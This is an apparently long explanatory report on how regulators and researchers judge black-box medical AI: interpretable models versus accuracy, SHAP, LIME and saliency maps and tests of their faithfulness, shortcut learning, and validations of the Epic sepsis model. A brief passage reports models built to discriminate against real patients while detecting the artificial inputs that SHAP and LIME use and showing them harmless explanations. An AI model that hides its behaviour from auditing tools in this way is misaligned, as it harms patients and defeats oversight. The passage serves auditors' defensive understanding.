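Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. An explanation that matches a black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Readable models also help people find errors in the data. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while correcting the data after reading the models improved performance significantly.

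Rudin proposes two rules. One would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. EMA's condition, read literally, is stricter than both because it can rule out a black box even when it performs better than an interpretable model.

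The philosopher Alex John London puts accuracy before explanation and thinks a general preference for simpler models can harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium affects mood. They have also followed convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London would rather have developers prove that a model works for a specific task, and forbid its use for other tasks.

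Much of this dispute depends on how much more accurate the black box is, which a developer can measure. If the black box finds ten more ill people per 1,000, choosing the transparent model means missing them, and London's argument is strong. In the heart-attack study, the best black box led by 0.001, so patients would lose almost nothing if developers chose the transparent model, as Rudin recommends. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but the examples mostly involve tabular data.

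The two disagree more deeply about cases like asthma. London argues that the pneumonia model correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who needs care. This is right, but somebody has to notice that the model is being misused. In the 1990s, researchers noticed because one of the models was readable. Running the network silently alongside doctors would not have helped, since asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care. A trial in which the network decided who went home might have revealed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk.

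London calls for prospective trials against usual care that measure outcomes important to patients. A comparison of test scores falls well short of this standard, so a company that cites London to defend a black box should expect an assessor to ask for such a trial.

Later writers divide along similar lines. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) finds inherently interpretable models the most promising way to ensure that results generalise and that doctors decide well with a machine's help. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

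### When the trial's design protects the result

In some uses a black box can be badly wrong without misleading the regulator. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) concerns one of these. PROCOVA is a statistical method for late-stage trials with a continuous outcome, such as a score on a memory test. It has three steps:

1. The company trains a model on patients from earlier studies to predict how each new participant would do on the control treatment, usually a placebo.
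2. It uses the expected accuracy of these predictions to work out how many participants the trial needs.
3. After the trial, it compares the two treatment groups while adjusting for each participant's predicted outcome.

The model can be a black box. The company that applied to EMA demonstrated the method with a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and a deep learning model, both trained on data from Alzheimer's patients.

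The adjustment in the last step is a form of analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a standard method that removes variation due to differences between patients at the start of the trial. If the prediction has a correlation of *r* with the real outcome, it accounts for *r*² of the variation, and the number of participants needed is multiplied by roughly 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.4, a trial that would have needed 500 people needs about 420.

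Suppose the model then turns out to be worthless. Its errors do not favour either group, because the company calculates every prediction from data collected before treatment and assigns the drug at random. EMA states that control of false positives, unbiased estimates and the coverage of confidence intervals do not depend on "the choice or performance of the prognostic model". The trial does lose power, meaning it is less likely to detect a drug that works. If the company had planned for 90% power with 420 people, it would have about 84%.

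This protection applies only if the company defines the prediction without using data from the trial and the trial is large enough for the usual approximations to hold. If the treatment groups differ in size, the company may need a more robust calculation of the uncertainty.

EMA did not qualify any procedure for building the model, because nobody can guarantee good predictions for every disease. It also wants companies to justify why they can expect an advantage over ordinary ANCOVA, which adjusts for a few named characteristics such as age. A complex model helps only if it captures relationships that a linear model misses. So even here the company compares its black box with a simpler method, although it does so for efficiency and would bear most of the consequences of a wrong choice itself.

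Few companies seem to have used the opportunity. Only a few submissions combine several measurements into one prognostic index, and not many use machine learning, according to notes of a May 2026 meeting between European regulators and industry statisticians, published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug-industry statisticians.

Randomisation does not give the same protection when a network measures the trial's outcome. Suppose a drug changes the colour of liver tissue without reducing inflammation, and the network scores the new colour as improvement. Its errors then occur mainly in the treated group, so randomisation cannot cancel them. The company therefore has to show that the network measures inflammation itself.

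## Producing explanations and checking them

A company whose network grades liver tissue in a drug trial has to show that the network responds to inflammation and not to the colour of the slide. The EMA names SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as ways to examine a black box, and the draft *Annex 22* calls for similar evidence when a manufacturer tests a model. These methods apply a fixed calculation to a finished model. They do not make the model transparent, and people often read more into the results than the calculation supports. An assessor needs to know what each method computes and how to check its faithfulness, which is how accurately its explanations reflect what the model does.

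### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP gives each input a share of one prediction. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes as each one joins, and averages the changes over every possible order. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

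share of *i* = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia using two facts, raised urea and fast breathing, and a patient has both. The baseline risk, with neither fact known, is 0.10. The predicted risk is 0.30 with only urea known, 0.20 with only breathing known, and 0.70 with both known. The two facts can be added in only two orders, urea first or breathing first.

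| Order | Change from urea | Change from breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Urea joins first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Breathing joins first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP share) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to exactly 0.60, the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Mathematicians call this property completeness, and it makes SHAP charts look like a full account of the prediction.

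A feature's SHAP share can differ from what the feature adds to the risk on its own. In the first model, the baseline risk is 0.10, abnormal urea alone adds 0.20 and abnormal breathing alone adds 0.10. A patient with both has a further 0.30 added, which SHAP splits equally, so the shares are 0.35 for urea and 0.25 for breathing. A second model with the same baseline might predict a risk of 0.45 for abnormal urea alone, 0.35 for abnormal breathing alone and 0.70 for both. It has no interaction, yet its SHAP shares are the same. If the patient's urea were normal, the first model would predict a risk of 0.20 and the second 0.35, but a doctor could not tell this from the chart. Extensions such as SHAP-IQ report interactions separately, which makes the explanation longer.

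Most real models have too many inputs for the full calculation, so the software estimates the shares from a random sample of groups. With images, it usually blocks out patches of pixels instead of single pixels.

### Why the baseline matters

A network built for two inputs cannot run with one. To calculate the output for "urea alone", SHAP keeps the patient's urea value, fills in breathing values from a background set of other patients, and averages the outputs. The developer chooses the background set.

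In the calculation above, the background patients had neither sign. If the developer instead takes them from a respiratory ward where everyone breathes fast but has normal urea, the baseline risk becomes 0.20. Adding this patient's fast breathing changes nothing, because all the background patients also breathe fast. Adding urea raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.70 in either order. The shares become 0.50 for urea and zero for breathing, although the patient and the model are the same as before. If half the background patients come from each group, the shares are 0.425 for urea and 0.125 for breathing.

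All three answers are correct, because each compares the patient with a different group of people. The zero does not prove that breathing has no effect on the model's output. A company that submits SHAP results should therefore say which patients form the background and why, and an assessor could reasonably ask for a second run with another plausible background set.

### LIME's local approximation

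LIME builds a simple model that imitates the black box for cases close to one patient's. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

How well this works depends on what "near" means. For example, a model might keep the risk at 0.10 until urea reaches 7 units, then add 0.05 for each further unit. If a patient's urea is 6 and LIME varies it between 5.5 and 6.5, the fitted line is flat and urea gets a weight of zero. Varying it between 2 and 10 instead makes the line slope upwards, so urea appears to matter. The software has a setting for this, but nobody can say in general which value is right.

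LIME and SHAP can explain the same patient's prediction differently without either being wrong. LIME estimates how small changes to the patient's data would affect the prediction, while SHAP compares the patient with a background group.

### How saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. A computer can work this out for every pixel in one pass back through the network.

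Grad-CAM, a widely used method for image networks, works on a coarser scale. Late in the network, the image has become a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes three steps:

1. It calculates the average gradient of the score for each grid, which becomes the grid's weight.
2. At every position, it multiplies each grid's value by its weight and adds up the products.
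3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original image.

Suppose two grids have weights of 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted total is 1.3 and the map is bright. Where the values are 0.1 and 0.9, the total is −0.7 and the map stays blank. A region that counted against the diagnosis therefore looks the same as one that had no effect on it.

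Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and gradually changes it into the real one. It scores each pixel by averaging the pixel's gradient along the way and multiplying this by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A pixel that is already black therefore scores zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, the dark band of air that reveals a collapsed lung would score close to zero.

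Occlusion is the easiest method to explain to a doctor. The software blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the saliency maps before and after.

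Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, either alone or combined with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines objects. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its values soon bore no relation to those in the original map, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

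In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit on a picture of a handwritten zero, so someone looking at that map would have thought the network had learned to recognise digits.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome depends on the task. On pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. It marked the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a randomized network. A published test result for a method is therefore weak evidence about a particular product. The developer can run the test on its own network and images, which takes little computation. Passing is a minimal requirement, since it shows only that the map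 depends on the network's weights.

### Removing what the map marks

A more direct test hides the regions that the explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. If hiding them makes no more difference than hiding random regions, the explanation is not faithful. Insertion reverses the test, starting from an empty image and restoring the top-ranked regions first.

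Hiding part of an image is the difficult step, because a black square is itself unusual on a scan and the network may react to it instead of the missing tissue. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters. The study applied seven saliency methods to a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It compared several ways of hiding regions, including blacking them out and, as this type of network allows, making the network skip the hidden patches. The table gives the average confidence that remained as more of the scan was hidden, so lower is better.

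| Order of hiding | Black patches | Network skips the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods look about as good as chance, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. When the network skips the patches, all three are clearly better than chance. A developer could make an explanation look good or useless by choosing the test procedure, so the test plan should specify the procedure in advance. The network in this study was right only 57% of the time, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network.

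Other ways of hiding pixels suit other networks. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) filled them in from neighbouring tissue on mammograms. In 94 to 99% of the images, removing the most strongly marked pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least marked first. By this test, the maps did contain information about what the networks used.

### Repeating the run

LIME uses randomly altered copies of a patient's data, so a second run can explain the same prediction differently. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that found qualitatively different explanations between runs. SHAP has a milder form of this problem when it samples groups of inputs.

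Developers can get the same chart every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, but this only hides the instability. A more informative test is to run the method with, say, 20 different seeds and report how often the top three inputs stay the same. If they change, the developer can draw more samples. If that does not help, the explanation is not fit to show to anyone.

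Retraining the network is a separate check. Jaheen did this for Grad-CAM and found that the gap in map quality between two patient groups varied as much across training runs as across network designs.

### Comparing maps with regions marked by experts

Doctors tend to judge a saliency map by whether it marks the disease. Researchers test this by having radiologists outline the lesion and checking whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. The results have often been poor. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays and found that all seven were worse at locating disease, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape.

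Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. The network was right 94% of the time, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27% of images. For pituitary tumours, the figures were 95% and 7%.

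A miss like this may mean that the map is wrong about the network, or that the map is right and the network is using something other than the tumour. Other researchers had already shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from non-tumour information, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. A faithful map of a network that did this should miss the tumour. Comparing the map with an expert's outline cannot show which explanation is correct, so an assessor also needs a removal test.

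Akter and colleagues then added a training goal that rewards the network for consistent maps when someone flips or crops the image. The brightest point now fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, and the maps looked more convincing. Faithfulness did not clearly improve. One of three measures improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. A company can apparently make its maps more convincing to a reviewer without making them more faithful.

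#### When maps are worse for some patients

Average results can also hide differences between patients. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so doctors would benefit most from a good map when the breast is dense. Jaheen tested three networks on 1,345 images of known cancers. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of images of less dense breasts and 44% of images of dense breasts.

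About half of this gap came from the mix of cases. Cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, and the maps perform worse on these than on solid lumps. After adjustment for such differences, Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons in the study.

Jaheen also used the removal and randomisation tests to look for the cause of the poorer maps in dense breasts. When the software painted over the cancer with surrounding tissue, the networks' scores fell less in dense breasts, so the networks relied less on the cancer there. Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap between the groups. The maps were therefore poorer partly because the networks were poorer on dense breasts. The study used one set of digitised film images, all with lesions that a radiologist had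 already found, so the gap may differ in size in modern screening.

### What an attribution cannot tell you

Even a correctly calculated SHAP value may not answer a doctor's question, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the predicted risk. Both low and high potassium are dangerous. Suppose a model uses potassium alone, and its average prediction over the background patients is 0.12. It predicts a risk of 0.20 for one patient with low potassium and for another with high potassium. With a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average, so both patients get +0.08, even though more potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

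Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution alone which of two things a model does near a patient, such as whether raising an input raises or lowers the risk. For model types flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks, the theorem states:

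specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here are the rates at which the user is guaranteed to be right under each of the two possible model behaviours. If the guaranteed rate is 90% for one behaviour, it is at most 10% for the other. Someone who ignores the explanation and guesses can do equally well. For any behaviour near the patient and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour far from the patient, where the baseline is.

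This describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular and three of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended much on that input near a given example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than chance on images. The datasets covered subjects such as wine and handwritten digits, so the results may not carry over exactly to clinical models.

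A simple remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether more potassium would raise a patient's predicted risk, the developer can change the potassium value and run the model again. This takes more computing as the number of inputs grows. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs in which, assuming a limit on how abruptly the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a 5% change in the inputs shifts the output by more than 1%. For most models, 20,000 runs take little computing.

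Despite the theorem, SHAP still correctly describes how a prediction differs from the baseline, and for a linear model it also correctly describes the effect of small changes in the inputs. But a SHAP value near zero cannot establish a company's claim that "SHAP shows that the model does not depend on ethnicity".

#### Models built to deceive

A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Pathak cites Slack and colleagues, who built models that made biased predictions while SHAP produced harmless explanations for them. SHAP and LIME both depend on artificial patients, many of them implausible, such as a 20-year-old with a 40-year smoking history. A model could detect such cases and make unbiased predictions for them while discriminating against real patients, and the explanation would then reflect the unbiased predictions.

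Few applicants are likely to attempt this. But even a model that wasn't designed to deceive can behave oddly on impossible patients, because its training data contained none, and this can distort its SHAP values. Measuring error rates directly in each group of real patients avoids the problem.

### Do these explanations give false reassurance?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known criticism of explanations of this kind. Its example is a heat map on a chest X-ray. The bright area may contain a cloudy patch of lung, a rib and the edge of the heart, and the map does not show which of these mattered, or whether the network responded to some texture that no radiologist would notice. A doctor who sees the cloudy patch will tend to assume that the network used it, and so gain confidence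 that the map does not justify. Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer thorough testing on varied patients, but think explanation methods can still be useful to developers and auditors.

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2021) also argue, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, that regulators should not require explanations in general, but should concentrate on whether a product is safe and effective, with clinical trials where appropriate. In their account, a second algorithm produces an explanation that fits the black box's outputs, so users only seem to understand the black box. Similar patients may also receive quite different explanations.

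The objection about a second algorithm applies more to LIME than to SHAP, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which calculate their results from the black box itself. These methods can still give false reassurance, because even an exact result is easy to misread, as the two potassium patients show. Mattioli and Pelillo add that researchers measure the wrong thing when they evaluate explanations by asking whether users find them plausible or satisfying, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation may create misplaced confidence.

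The 2026 studies support the critics on this point. In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, most methods marked the lesion in a malignant scan, but their faithfulness scores differed considerably, so a doctor could not have picked out the better methods by eye.

This criticism applies less to EMA's position than it may seem, because the agency asks for explanations in addition to test results and never accepts a SHAP chart as proof that a model works. Its wish for explanations of individual predictions while the model is in use is harder to defend, because a busy doctor who sees one map and has no time to check it may be reassured by it. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations help them catch errors.

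### Finding shortcuts during development

A developer is in a much better position than a doctor to use an imperfect explanation. The developer can look for a pattern across thousands of saliency maps and test it with an experiment. If the maps were misleading, the experiment won't confirm the pattern, and the developer will have lost an afternoon's work.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined several models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right. These marks differed between the hospitals that supplied the positive and negative images. The models had partly learned to recognise the hospital, and their performance fell on images from other hospitals.

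Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, also describe current methods as better suited to developers and auditors than to clinicians. They started from a model whose reasoning takes the form of 301 logical rules, a type of model that AI experts generally regard as explainable. They then ranked the factors that appeared most often in the rules, which allowed a check against medical knowledge. The top factor for arm swelling after breast cancer treatment was body mass index, as doctors would expect.

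Explanations are much more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. If the maps for the company's liver network highlight the edge of the slide, engineers can crop the edge and see whether the grades change. If the maps highlight inflamed tissue, the network may still be responding to stain colour. A change in stain colour affects the whole slide, including the inflamed parts, and a map shows which areas influenced the grade but not which features of those areas did. To rule out colour, the company has to recolour the images and run the network again.

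### The UK regulator's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has tried out some of these methods with a company called OncoFlow in its AI Airlock. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where developers and the regulator test products together before settling what the rules should require. OncoFlow, which worked on explainability, was one of four companies that completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

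OncoFlow's software prepares cases for the meetings at which hospital specialists decide on cancer treatment. One part extracts facts from written reports, and another matches those facts to treatment guidelines. The company compared hand-written extraction rules, large language models and a mixture of the two, using 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at a London hospital trust. It expected the rules to be easier to explain and the language models to perform better.

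The rules performed poorly, picking out dates and numbers but failing to connect findings across differently written reports. The best language model setup extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy. This resembles the comparison the EMA wants from drug developers, although a stronger transparent baseline might have made the comparison more convincing. In the matching task, the best model found the relevant guideline passages 92% of the time.

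The team then applied SHAP, SHAP-IQ and LIME. In the extraction task, distant metastasis and the status of HER2, a tumour marker that affects the choice of drug, had the most influence on the output. In the matching task, LIME ranked lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size highest. An oncologist would consider all of these. Clinicians judged whether the outputs were meaningful and trustworthy, which tests plausibility and would not have caught an explanation that was sensible but wrong.

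Two other features may have been more useful. The software quoted the guideline passages behind each suggestion, so a doctor could judge whether those passages applied to the patient without trusting an explanation of how the model worked. The team also had the model write out its reasoning, and reported that this made errors easier to trace. Drapeau's doubts about the reasons a language model gives apply to that reasoning too.

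OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and 15 wanted to know how the model weighted clinical features. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were content with a brief summary. Only one would have accepted a recommendation without any reasoning. The sample was small, and the survey recorded clinicians' stated preferences without testing what improves their decisions.

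#### What the workshop concluded

In March 2025 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, academics and companies to discuss the OncoFlow case. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records their views, which are not formal policy. Participants thought regulators mainly need explanations of a model's overall behaviour and clinicians need explanations of individual cases. Because too much detail could overwhelm users, participants favoured a short summary with the option to see more. They also wanted software to show what information it had left out.

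Participants were wary of SHAP and LIME because both methods are themselves hard to explain, and the factors they pick out may not match clinical reasoning. Some participants suggested running several methods and looking for agreement. This is a reasonable check, but SHAP and LIME both rely on artificial patients, and this shared weakness could cause them to agree.

The workshop report also lists conclusions from earlier MHRA work, including that explanation methods often add another layer to interpret without revealing how the model works, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. OncoFlow's results seem to conflict with the second conclusion, at least for free-text reports, where the simple rules failed.

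The pilot found that the UK's 2002 device regulations do not deal with explainability, transparency or interpretability. Many devices in use, some of them in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable. Where full explainability is impossible, BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard on risk management for machine learning, calls for the manufacturer to justify the opacity and provide suitable mitigations. This is closer than anything in the EMA's section 2.5.5 to the idea that other safeguards can make up for a missing explanation, but the standard concerns devices and still calls for a justification.

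The MHRA's pilot report recommends guidance under which developers would fit explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time the user has. The report also calls for better user training and encourages aids such as confidence indicators. It sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. The programme's second phase, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), covered other subjects, including how to monitor devices and manage changes to them after approval.

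## Testing robustness and acting when a model falls short

Evidence that a black-box model will work at another hospital has to come from tests, because a saliency map that looks right does not show this. A doctor who uses the CURB-65 pneumonia score can foresee some of its failures without any data. For example, kidney disease raises urea, so a patient who has it may get a point that has nothing to do with pneumonia. An assessor cannot list a network's likely failures in this way, so the tests need to vary whatever might plausibly cause it to fail.

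### Which tests carry more weight

The test data must not have been used in development. EMA strongly encourages developers to separate the test patients before any processing that uses figures from the whole group. Suppose a company rescales every blood value by the average of all 2,000 patients, and only then sets 400 aside for testing. The average includes those 400, so a little information about them has reached the training data.

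EMA wants non-transparent models meant for late-stage trials tested prospectively, because splitting the data early does not prevent every leak of test data into model development. A patient who first came to the hospital after the developer froze the model cannot have influenced it. For low-risk uses, older held-out data may be enough, according to Westman's slides for EFSPI.

A developer that has only old data can still test how a model performs over time, for example by training it on patients from 2019 to 2022 and testing it on those from 2023. This imitates use after launch, when treatments, scanners and record-keeping have changed. EMA expects an analysis of this kind, and another for classes that are rare in the data.

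Breaking results down by site, equipment and patient group can reveal poor performance that an overall average hides. If a model is right for 870 of 950 adults and 30 of 50 children, its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy in children is 60%. Fifty children are also too few for a firm conclusion, because the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. A developer who wants to make a claim about the model's performance in children has to recruit more of them.

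The developer should fix the pass mark before the test, because a mark chosen afterwards can be set to fit the result. Reusing a test set also undermines the pass mark. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are unrelated. On the same 200 test cases, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck. A company that reported only that score would then pass a mark of 83% with a model whose true accuracy is below it. This is the practical reason for EMA's rule that a revised model needs a completely new test set.

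### A network that recognised the hospital

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the development data for a reason that has little to do with the disease. The COVID-19 models that responded to letters on the edge of the X-ray had learned one. An earlier study of pneumonia, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), measured how much such a shortcut can inflate a test score.

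Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. The network had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

Another network in the study could tell which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A program that used only the institution, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled test but 0.5, no better than chance, within either institution.

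When Zech and colleagues chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common in those from both institutions, the model performed as well in Indiana as at the institutions that supplied the images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in the images from one institution as in those from the other, performance rose at the training institutions but not in Indiana.

The network had not been trained on the held-out patients in this study, but the shortcut worked on them too. An assessor who asks for separate results from each site would see the problem at once, and a test at an outside hospital would usually show it. Neither check helps when the shortcut exists everywhere, which may well have been true of the link between asthma and low risk in the 1990s pneumonia project.

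### The Epic sepsis model

One of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals may have relied on shortcuts based on doctors' own behaviour. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives.

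*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the model as a penalised logistic regression. Such models are fairly simple, and this one was opaque mainly because it was proprietary, so the case offers little evidence about neural networks as such. But it shows what can happen when hundreds of hospitals adopt a model before outsiders have tested it.

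#### The 2021 validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

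At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases the model caught, so only about one in 38 flagged stays involved sepsis that had not been treated with antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Developers and assessors therefore need to agree on what counts as a case before they debate a model's AUC.

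Later tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Researchers looked for the cause in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The evidence suggests that this kind of model does worse where patients are more complex and sepsis is more common.

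#### Predicting what doctors already suspected

A second Michigan study tested how well the model performed before treatment began. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients at that stage. Wong and colleagues note that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so the model appears to predict sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

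The remedy is to test the model only on predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected the condition, such as an order for a blood culture. Developers of other hospital models could run the same test, because medical records contain many clues to what staff were thinking.

#### What happened to the product

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, using data collected after the hospitals switched it on. The table shows results at the score threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study.

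| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because no reliable score existed yet | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown any suspicion, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80 at Michigan.

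The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied so much that no hospital could safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the 60% figure excludes patients who already had sepsis by then. If those patients are counted as missed, the model finds about 42% of cases at Michigan.

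Wong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in testing a model that is already in use. Their definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order both, which would make the model look more accurate. The sepsis rate did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by running the second version with its scores hidden from staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 from 2024. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the standard definition of sepsis they used.

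Under the definition that gave an overall AUROC of 0.89, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and those patients rarely had sepsis, so ranking them low was easy. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

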